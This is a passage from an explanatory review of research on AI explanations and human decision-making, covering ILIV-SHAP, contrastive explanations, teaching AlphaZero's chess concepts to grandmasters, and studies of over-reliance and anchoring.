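The explanations in Bauer and colleagues' experiments covered many signals, including some that participants may already have weighed well. Most feature attributions do the same, and they rank the signals in the same order for every reader. An estate agent who prices area correctly but forgets balconies would gain most from learning about the balcony, but SHAP gives area the larger number for the flat priced at 260.

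In their 2024 analysis of deepfake detection, Guo and colleagues suggested explaining the signals that would add little to the AI's predictions but a lot to people's decisions. If a signal would add a lot to both, the AI's predictions lack that information too, so the AI can't help. This comparison identifies what people miss in general, and the same group later developed ILIV-SHAP to decide what to point out in a particular case.

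### How ILIV-SHAP works

While SHAP measures a signal's effect on the AI's prediction, ILIV-SHAP measures how much the signal improves the decision of an ideal reasoner who has both the AI's prediction and the person's unaided decision. ILIV is short for instance-level agent-complementary information value, which is the complementary information value of a single prediction. The calculation in Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper has four steps:

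1. Collect people's unaided decisions on cases with known outcomes, and work out how an ideal reasoner would combine such a decision with the AI's prediction.
2. Calculate what the AI would predict on average if it knew only some of the signals, as SHAP does.
3. Give the reasoner this partial prediction as if it were the AI's real one, along with the person's decision, and record the payoff.
4. Add one more signal, record how much the payoff rises, and average the rise over every possible order of adding signals.

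Suppose the AI priced the flat at 260, an agent guessed 240, and the flat sold for 250. Suppose also that, judging by earlier flats, the best forecast is the average of the AI's price and the agent's guess. A smaller squared error means a higher payoff.

| Signals the AI knows | AI's price | Reasoner's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 225 | 232.5 | 306 |
| Area only | 245 | 242.5 | 56 |
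| Balcony only | 240 | 240 | 100 |
| Both | 260 | 250 | 0 |

Area reduces the squared error by 250 if it comes first and by 100 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 175. The balcony's score is 131. These scores don't show whether a signal raised or lowered the price, so a reader still needs SHAP's +20 and +15 for that.

The agent's guesses affect the scores by changing how much the reasoner relies on the AI. If her guesses already contained everything useful in the AI's prices, the reasoner would ignore the AI and both scores would be zero. SHAP would still give +20 and +15.

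At the other extreme, suppose the AI is always exactly right, so the flat sold for 260. The reasoner then ignores the agent, and the scores are 700 for area and 525 for the balcony. The scores would be the same even if the agent priced area perfectly and forgot only the balcony. ILIV-SHAP divides the value of the AI's whole prediction among the signals behind it, so it can assign value to a signal the person already uses well.

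The method also needs earlier unaided decisions. In practice these may come from other people, in which case the scores describe what a typical person misses. The scores would also go out of date as people learned.

### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP in the experiment that disguised two signals as Feature X and Feature Y. They preregistered it, recording their plans before collecting the data. The 421 participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's price. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus.

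About half of the participants worked with an AI trained on all six features, and the rest worked with an AI trained on only the four that people could read. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two AIs about equally accurate. The first AI's prices were off by 14.3% on average, and the second's by 14.5%. The first AI could still add more to people's guesses because it used the two disguised features.

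Participants saw the AI's price alone, the price with SHAP values, or the price with both SHAP values and ILIV-SHAP. The third version used ILIV-SHAP to rank the features and highlight those that added enough to what people already knew to raise their bonus by at least $0.25. On one screen, Feature Y ranked first even though the lack of a fireplace had lowered the AI's price by more than twice as much.

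The table shows how far people's average error fell, in percentage points of the sale price, once they had seen the AI's price.

| AI | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Uses the four readable features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

SHAP alone made almost no difference with either AI. With the AI that used all six features, adding ILIV-SHAP reduced people's error by about one point more than SHAP alone did.

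With the other AI, adding ILIV-SHAP made the improvement about one point smaller, and people did worse than with no explanation. Guo and colleagues don't report a direct test of that difference, but the 95% intervals do not overlap (4.80 to 5.83 with ILIV-SHAP and 5.90 to 6.76 with no explanation). This AI's highlights could fall only on features that people could already read. Participants may have counted those features twice, as people seem to have done in the investment game, but the experiment didn't test this.

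An AI with more to add was not necessarily more helpful. Averaged over the three kinds of explanation, the two AIs reduced error by 6.24 and 5.96 points, which is not a reliable difference. With no explanation, the AI with less to add helped slightly more.

All these intervals are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if every guess were independent, but the 840 guesses in the group with the best result came from only 70 people, and one person's guesses tend to resemble each other.

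Even if the one-point gain is real, it doesn't show that anyone learned to use Feature X or Feature Y, because the AI's price was still on the screen when people revised their estimates. People may have taken a highlight as a sign that the AI had information they didn't, and so trusted its price more for that house. Their estimates were further from the AI's price on average than those of people who saw SHAP alone, so they didn't follow it more overall, but they may have chosen better when to follow it. A test of learning would have people price new houses without the AI.

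The experiment also favoured ILIV-SHAP, because the researchers made sure that the AI had information people could not work out. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Outside the laboratory, the AI may have less information that people lack, but a signal with a meaningful name may also be easier to learn than "Feature Y".

### Explaining the difference between two answers

The exercise-choice experiment mentioned in the previous section did test people without help (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*). Its system uses one model to choose an exercise and a second to predict what an average person would choose. The system then finds where the two choices differ, and a language model explains those differences, adding some everyday knowledge to connect them.

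An ordinary explanation might say that an exercise is good for the heart and easy on the knees. If the person would probably have chosen another exercise that is just as good for the heart, a contrastive explanation mentions only the knees. This makes it shorter and directs attention to what the person may have overlooked.

In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' own skill at the task significantly more than ordinary explanations did, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This is better evidence of learning than the house-price result, although the study measured only short-term effects.

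Some of the benefit may have come from just comparing two options, rather than from predicting people's mistakes. A fourth group saw the AI's choice contrasted with a random alternative and learned less than the group shown predicted human choices, but the difference was only marginally significant. A fifth group chose first and then saw their own choice compared with the AI's. They learned about as much as the group shown predicted choices, but felt less competent and less in control. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a model of each individual might do better than their single model of an average person.

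### Training the display on people's decisions

A designer can also skip the explanation and search directly for a display that leads people to good decisions. In *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) train a neural network to produce such displays. The network changes how a case looks and never shows people a prediction.

A computer can't calculate how a small change in a display will change a person's decision. The researchers therefore show people some displays, record their decisions, and train a second network to imitate them. They adjust the display until the second network makes good decisions, then try the new display on people and repeat the cycle. The second network doesn't have to imitate people exactly, as long as it shows which changes would help.

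In one task, people had to say whether a cloud of points formed an X or an O. Each cloud looked random from most angles but formed its letter from the right one. At first the display showed the cloud from an angle that didn't reveal the letter. After five rounds of training, each with at most 20 questions, the network had found an angle from which people were right every time.

Hilgard and colleagues also train their system to highlight the words in a film review that help readers judge the review. LIME, by contrast, highlights the words that influenced a classifier's prediction. In one of the examples, these included "movie", which doesn't indicate whether the reviewer enjoyed the film.

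This approach works best when people can recognise a signal but have trouble finding it. It doesn't teach them to find the signal themselves, so someone who goes back to the raw point cloud still has to search for the right angle. The display also doesn't have to match any AI's decision rule, because the training rewards only good decisions.

### Which signal to teach first

The signal that would add the most information may be the wrong one to show if people misread it. For example, weather apps usually show humidity because people know roughly what it means, although the dew point better predicts how uncomfortable the air will feel. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice mathematically. In its model, an AI chooses which signals to show a person, who interprets them using their own weights. Each time the person sees a signal,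 their weight for it can move closer to the right one.

In their example, a doctor can run up to three tests to assess a patient. Each test the doctor runs adds to the average error the squared difference between the weight the doctor gives it and the right weight. A skipped test adds the squared right weight, because its information is lost.

| Test | Right weight | Doctor's weight | Error if run | Error if skipped |
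|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.2500 | 0.0900 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |

For a single patient, the AI should recommend tests 2 and 3, which gives an error of 0.0925. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so much that running it does more harm than skipping it.

The answer changes if the doctor learns. Suppose the doctor learns a test's right weight by running it once. Recommending all three tests then gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Recommending only tests 2 and 3 gives an error of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns the right weight for test 1. After two patients, recommending only tests 2 and 3 still has the lower total error, at 0.1825. After three, its total is 0.2725, so recommending all three is better.

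The AI's designers may care less about later patients than about the current one. In this example, teaching is better in the long run if each patient counts for more than 64% as much as the one before. Noti and colleagues prove more generally that the AI can get the best possible results by recommending the same set of signals every time. That set becomes more informative as the designers give later decisions more weight or the person learns faster.

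The model contains no explanations, but an explanation could reduce the accuracy lost while the doctor learns. If it lowered the doctor's weight for test 1 from 0.8 to below 0.6, running the test would immediately do less harm than skipping it, and the AI would no longer have to choose between teaching and short-term accuracy. That would be a large change. The property experts in Bauer and colleagues' second study moved about a quarter of the way towards the SHAP values, and a proportional shift would lower this doctor's weight only to 0.675.

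The results also rest on generous assumptions. In most of the analysis, the AI has access to the right weights, the person's current weights and how fast the person learns. The person always follows the recommendation and eventually learns the right weight for any signal they keep seeing. Participants in the investment game could not have learned the weights this way because they received no feedback.

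*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses one short tip at a time for people making a series of related decisions. It compares their actions with the best strategy, focusing on the actions that affect the result, and picks the tip that would most reduce the difference. In experiments, these tips improved performance significantly more than tips chosen in more intuitive ways. Participants also combined the tips with their own experience to find additional strategies, which they could not have done by only following the tips.

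### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In the studies described so far, designers knew which signals to consider, such as the six features of a house. In chess, nobody has a list of the concepts AlphaZero uses, so researchers have to find them before they can ask which ones people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the chess study described earlier, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) search for these concepts inside the program.

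The researchers treat a concept as a pattern in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations. The researchers compare the network's activity along the continuation AlphaZero selects with its activity along weaker ones, and look for a simple pattern that is consistently stronger or weaker in the selected one. They search only in positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero choose different moves, because these positions are more likely to involve advanced ideas.

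Most of the concepts are not worth teaching, so they go through two filters. The first tests whether an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn the concept, using a version that rarely chooses the final version's move in positions where the concept applies. It trains on some of these positions and is then tested on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter is meant to keep only concepts that are new to people. A concept passes if its pattern resembles the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games more closely than its activity on grandmasters' games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The grandmasters' games show what people do without the AI, much like the unaided decisions in ILIV-SHAP. They are an imperfect record of what people know, because a player may understand an idea but avoid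 it as too risky or too hard to calculate in the time available.

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts without help. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

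| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the black king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

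Grandmasters' results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one of the concepts where results got worse, AlphaZero gains space on the board rather than immediately winning back lost material. One grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but afterwards rejected the right move in a new position, because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

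Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. There were 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so it should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but the estimate would be much less precise than reported.

Four grandmasters are also too few to generalize from to other players. No comparison group took both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so we can't tell whether the second set happened to be easier. The lesson may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, although top players do that anyway. Still, they couldn't improve by copying an answer on the screen, so despite its size, the study is a more direct test of learning than the house-price experiment.

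### Learning from a model's internals

The chess study is a small example of a proposal called *microscope AI*. Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 essay, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, based on conversations with Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the inside of neural networks. The proposal is to train a model on a large amount of data, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge. Olah's example is Google Translate. People normally just use its translations, but with microscope AI they would also be able to learn what the model knows about language.

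The approach appeals to Olah partly for safety reasons, because a model that people only study takes no actions. But Olah also thought such systems were unlikely to compete with AI agents that act directly. In a later review posted under Hubinger's essay, Daniel Filan pointed out that Go had already provided a test. Players had learned a lot from the moves and winning chances that strong programs gave them, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking inside the programs.

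The chess study only partly answers that objection. The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose the lessons, but the grandmasters learned from its moves and continuations, which a chess program can show without anyone looking inside it. The AI student learned more from positions chosen to illustrate a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The researchers did not make the same comparison with people, so the grandmasters might have improved as much by studying AlphaZero's solutions to other difficult puzzles.

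## Do explanations improve decisions, or only agreement with the AI?

Unlike the grandmasters, people in most experiments on AI explanations can see the AI's answer while they decide, and the researchers record only how often people are right and how often they agree with the AI. People can score well on both measures without changing how they use the evidence.

### The average effect

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the older experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

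People working with an AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Explanations made almost no difference to either figure.

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 142 | 228 |
| Compared with people alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.25 | −0.21 |

This comparison is rough, because the experiments with explanations may have used different tasks and AIs than the experiments without them. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues thought the result was clear enough to suggest that researchers shift their attention from explanations to other things, such as how people and AIs divide the work.

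A newer synthesis by the same team is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

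People working with an AI gained more over people working alone when the AI was better at the task than they were. In that case, people can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, so explanations that only increased agreement could produce the same gain.

### How two opposite effects cancel out

Suppose an AI judges whether each of 100 videos is fake or genuine, and is right about 80 of them. Someone who sees only its predictions accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting the other 10 wrong predictions also gives the right answer, because there are only two options, so this person makes 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions. The table shows how three imaginary explanations might affect these numbers.

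| What the person sees | Right predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Explanation that wins over 4 more of each | 68 | 14 | 74 |
| Explanation that raises both acceptance rates by 10 points | 72 | 12 | 80 |
| Explanation that helps people spot errors | 68 | 6 | 82 |

In the second row, the explanation changes eight decisions but not the total number correct, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it had no effect.

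*Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Its simplest measure is the share of the AI's wrong predictions that people accept. *Under-reliance* is the opposite mistake, and its simplest measure is the share of correct predictions that people reject. When people see only the AI's prediction, over-reliance is 50% and under-reliance is 20%.

In the third row, accuracy rises only because the person trusts the AI more, as many of Lai and Tan's participants seem to have done. If there are two possible answers and the AI is right with probability *p*, raising both acceptance rates by the same amount changes accuracy by

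(2*p* − 1) × the rise in acceptance

Agreeing with an AI 10 percentage points more often raises people's accuracy by 6 points if the AI is right 80% of the time, but not at all if it is right half the time. An explanation that merely persuades people to agree will therefore look most useful in experiments where the AI is very accurate.

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper counts this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but states that it is not evidence that people became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

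### What counts as over-reliance?

The simple measure counts some cases in which the AI had no influence. If someone already thinks a fake video is genuine and the AI agrees, the person has accepted a wrong prediction but would have made the same mistake alone. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed between two answers would also match about half of its wrong predictions.

One remedy is to ask people for an answer before they see the AI's. When the two answers differ, researchers can count how often people switch to a right answer or keep a right answer of their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used this kind of measure, ten used the simple one, and two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Over-reliance figures from different experiments are therefore often not comparable. Asking for a first answer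 may also change how people use the AI's advice, which is what researchers are trying to measure.

### Equally accurate people and AIs

Many early studies reported that explanations improved decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight of these studies and pointed out that in every one, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In a nutrition study, for example, people scored 46% alone and 74% with the AI, while the AI alone scored 75%. When the AI is this much better than people, they can improve a lot by accepting almost everything it suggests.

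Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged 50 of the beer or book reviews in Guo and colleagues' later reanalysis, or answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests logical reasoning. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 people, who learned after every answer whether they were right. In the review tasks, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

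Everyone who worked with the AI saw its prediction and confidence. Some groups also saw reasons for the predicted answer, and others saw reasons for the two most likely answers. For the reviews, these reasons were highlighted words or phrases.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted answer gave 88%. As in the reanalysis, none of the explanations reliably improved accuracy on the reviews, even when a researcher had picked out a convincing phrase by hand. They didn't reliably help on the LSAT questions either.

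On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which the totals don't show. The second row of the imaginary example has the same pattern. Showing reasons for both answers weakened this pattern somewhat.

Book reviews were an exception, so the split may not be a general rule. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its reasons were about five points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious mistakes early on and became warier. They also say, though, that people and the AI tended to fail on the same book reviews, which would have made the mistakes harder to notice.

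The researchers also tried a compromise in which the AI gave reasons only for its own answer when it was confident, and for both answers when it wasn't. People agreed with the AI less when it wasn't confident, but their accuracy didn't improve. This may be because people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one, and because the AI was confident in some of its wrong answers.

### An experiment in which agreement did not rise

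In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) did not find that explanations made people more accurate or more likely to agree with the AI. They asked 300 people to make 50 decisions each. Half the participants predicted whether someone had a high income, with an AI that was right about 84% of the time. The other half predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, with an AI that was right about 69% of the time. Some participants in each half worked without the AI, others saw its prediction, and the rest saw the prediction with a short rule stating which facts about the person were enough to produce it.

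The AI's predictions helped people judge incomes but not reoffending, and adding explanations brought no reliable further improvement on either task. People accepted correct predictions more often than wrong ones, whether or not they saw an explanation. Only 14 of the 200 people who worked with an AI were more accurate than it was. Of those 14, ten predicted reoffending without explanations and three predicted it with them.

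With 50 people in each group, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects and could easily have missed a five-point rise in agreement like the one in the 2026 experiment. But it does show why explanations need to be compared with predictions alone. On the income task, people who saw explanations clearly did better than people who worked alone. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without a group that saw only predictions, the explanations would have seemed to work. The favourable result in the 2026 synthesis also comes from a comparison with people working alone.

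### What people need in order to overrule an AI

The imaginary alien who sorted texts without understanding them had no grounds for rejecting any prediction. People usually know something about the task, and how much they know makes a large difference. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of several tasks. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 of the AI's wrong predictions.

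In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they decided whether to overrule an AI. Participants predicted either a person's income from census data or a person's profession from an online biography. They judged 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's help. The researchers picked the cases so that the AI was wrong about six of them.

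Participants saw LIME explanations for half of the cases. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. With the LIME explanations, they accepted too many wrong predictions and were no more accurate than they had been alone. With the similar cases, they accepted fewer wrong predictions and did better than either they or the AI did alone.

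The recordings suggest three reasons why people overruled the AI. Some already had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul goods can earn a lot, and ignored the AI's prediction. Others disagreed with the weight the AI gave to a feature and took this as a sign that the prediction was unreliable. People also overruled the AI when they thought it would handle that kind of case badly, and a similar case it had got wrong was good evidence of that.

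People without a strong view tended to look for something wrong in the explanation and accept the prediction if they found nothing. One participant who didn't know much about an occupation went along with the AI, saying the explanation seemed believable. The coloured words in the biographies may have made this worse. Some participants said they scanned the colours and thought less about the text. People found it easier to ignore the similar cases until they had formed their own view.

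Explanations also led people to reinterpret the evidence. When the AI predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant decided the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction. That might be a real insight or a way of explaining away the AI's mistake, and the participant can't tell which from the explanation.

This study's numbers are weak evidence. Each person saw three wrong predictions with each kind of explanation, so the comparison rests on 78 decisions per explanation type. Most participants knew a lot about machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful. The similar cases also came with true answers, so they gave people information about incomes and professions that LIME did not. Raees and Papangelis list both feature-based and example-based explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

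### Do people read the explanations?

People can't learn from an explanation they don't read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. It either gave no explanation or showed which facts mattered, using highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

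In the second round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

These figures probably underestimate how much people read. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer and found that the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them. They took about four times as long with a paragraph of text as with no explanation, so they don't seem to have ignored explanations altogether.

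People's accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, about what they would have scored by copying the AI every time. Those who decided in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. People could therefore do well on this task without studying the explanations. The gap doesn't mean that reading them did harm, because the slow decisions were probably the harder ones.

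### Can an explanation persuade without describing the AI?

The LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment contained no information about how the AI had reached its predictions. The researchers knew of no method that could generate sensible explanations, so one of them shortened a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote similar arguments for the wrong answers. These explanations still made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

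People may have responded to the content of the arguments, which did address the question. But Lai and Tan's random highlights also seem to have persuaded people, even though they gave no reasons. Longer explanations may also be more persuasive. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

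More agreement after an explanation is therefore poor evidence that people have understood the AI's rule. An explanation can also raise agreement by offering a plausible argument or just by giving the impression that the AI has reasons.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers because checking them often isn't worth the effort. In their account, a person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer, and tends to choose whichever option is most worth the effort.

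Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points, effort takes points away, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer takes no effort and earns 8 points on average. Solving an easy maze takes away 1 point and solving a hard one takes away 5. Checking a path drawn on the maze takes away 0.5, and checking the same path written out as "left, up, right" takes away 3. If the check shows that the AI is wrong, which happens 20% of the time, the person has to solve the maze. Checking a drawn path through a hard maze therefore earns 10 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 8.5 points on average, compared with 8 for accepting the AI's answer unchecked.

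| Maze | Accept | Solve alone | Check drawn path | Check written path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 9 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| Hard | 8 | 5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Hard, right answer worth 40 | 32 | 35 | 38.5 | 36 |

On the easy maze, people do best to solve it themselves even without an explanation, so there is no over-reliance for an explanation to reduce. On the hard maze, accepting the AI's answer is the best choice unless the explanation draws the path on the maze. Describing the path in words doesn't help because checking the description takes too much effort. If the reward is large enough, people do best to solve the maze or check the answer whether or not they see an explanation.

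Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Whenever it named a wrong exit, its path there went through a wall.

The results mostly fitted the account:

- Drawing the path made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes and reduced it on hard ones, where accuracy also rose. It made no reliable difference on medium mazes, although the researchers had expected a reduction.
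- Written paths led to more over-reliance than drawn ones on medium and hard mazes, and were no better than showing the prediction alone.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

In the last study, people placed more value on explanations that were easier to use and on explanations of harder mazes.

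This account may explain why explanations failed elsewhere. To check whether highlighted words give a fair picture of a beer review, people have to read the review, and then they hardly need the AI. In a sample of written comments from Bansal and colleagues' participants, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 used them to skim the text. Spillner and colleagues' participants also behaved much as this account predicts, since checking an answer has little benefit when the AI agrees with it.

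But effort can't fully explain whether people catch the AI's mistakes. Reading two extra biographies takes longer than glancing at highlighted words, yet people in the think-aloud study accepted fewer wrong predictions after seeing similar cases. An explanation also has to contain information that reveals the mistake. The explanations in the maze experiments always did, because the researchers designed them to, but Fok and Weld's examples show that highlights often don't.

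### What agreement shows about the use of signals

Someone who checked 30 drawn paths would have avoided many mistakes but might be no better at solving mazes on their own. Most of these experiments measured only whether explanations reduced over-reliance, not whether they taught people to use a signal.

Over-reliance can also come from either learning the AI's decision rule or copying its answers. Suppose two people work with an AI that is right about 80 of 100 videos. One has learned its rule perfectly and applies it to every video, while the other copies its answers without looking. Both agree with the AI every time, so they score 80% and accept all 20 wrong predictions. They differ only once the AI is gone, when the learner still scores 80% and the copier has to rely on whatever they could do before.

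So the split that Bansal and colleagues found doesn't prove that people followed the AI blindly, because people who adopted the AI's weights would also have repeated more of its mistakes. It seems unlikely that people adopted the weights on the LSAT questions, where the explanations had nothing to do with them. For the beer reviews, accuracy and agreement alone can't show whether people adopted the weights or followed the AI blindly.

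Agreement with an AI may even fall when people learn from it. A person who is good at spotting unnatural voices might learn from the AI to look for flickering faces as well. If the AI doesn't process sound, this person may then correctly overrule it more often.

Bauer and colleagues' method for estimating how much weight people give each fact would suit Alufaisan and colleagues' tasks, because each participant made 50 decisions about people described by a short list of facts. The analysis would have to include the AI's prediction as a separate input. Otherwise, someone who only copied the AI would appear to have adopted its weights.

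Some indirect evidence comes from what people say they used. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the AI also used its explanations somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence relied on the AI less. These results don't show which came first. In Chen and colleagues' recordings, one participant agreed that age mattered for income but was surprised by how much weight the AI gave it, and others changed their minds about a feature while reading an explanation. The study did not test whether participants judged later cases differently without the AI.

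## Does seeing the AI's answer first anchor people's judgment?

People who see the AI's answer before studying a case may study it differently. Someone who knows that the AI classified a video as fake might look only for signs that it is fake, or not look at all. An explanation shown with the answer could then serve mainly as a reason to accept it.

*Anchoring* is the tendency for a judgment to be closer to an answer seen first than the evidence behind that answer warrants. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with irrelevant numbers, and any movement towards an irrelevant number is a mistake. An AI's answer usually contains information, so people should move somewhat towards it. Researchers have to work out how much movement the answer justifies before they can call any movement beyond that anchoring.

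### How far should people move?

The usual measure is the share of the distance to the AI's answer that a person covers:

share moved = (final judgment − first judgment) / (AI's answer − first judgment)

Suppose an estate agent values a flat at 160, sees that the AI's price is 120, and settles on 130. She has moved 75% of the way to the AI's price (30 out of 40). 0% would mean she ignored the AI, and 100% would mean she copied it.

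Whether 75% is too much depends on how accurate the two estimates are and how far their errors overlap. If neither tends to be too high or too low, the share that gives the smallest squared error on average is

(h² − r × h × a) / (h² + a² − 2 × r × h × a)

where h is the typical size of the agent's errors, a is the typical size of the AI's, and r is the correlation between them. The table gives the price she should settle on in three cases.

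| Agent's typical error | AI's typical error | Best price if errors are unrelated | Best price if r is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| 20 | 10 | 128 | 120 |
| 10 | 20 | 152 | 160 |

If the agent is at least as accurate as the AI, her estimate of 130 is too close to the AI's price. If the AI's errors are half the size of hers, she should have moved slightly further towards the AI's price. When their errors are correlated, the more accurate estimate should get even more weight, and at a correlation of 0.5 the less accurate one in the last two rows should get none.

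According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), it is generally reasonable to move halfway toward advice that is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, but people move only about 30% of the way on average. People therefore often give advice too little weight, which is the opposite of anchoring on it. The paper also cites general practitioners who moved about 54% of the way when they used an AI to assess cancer risk.

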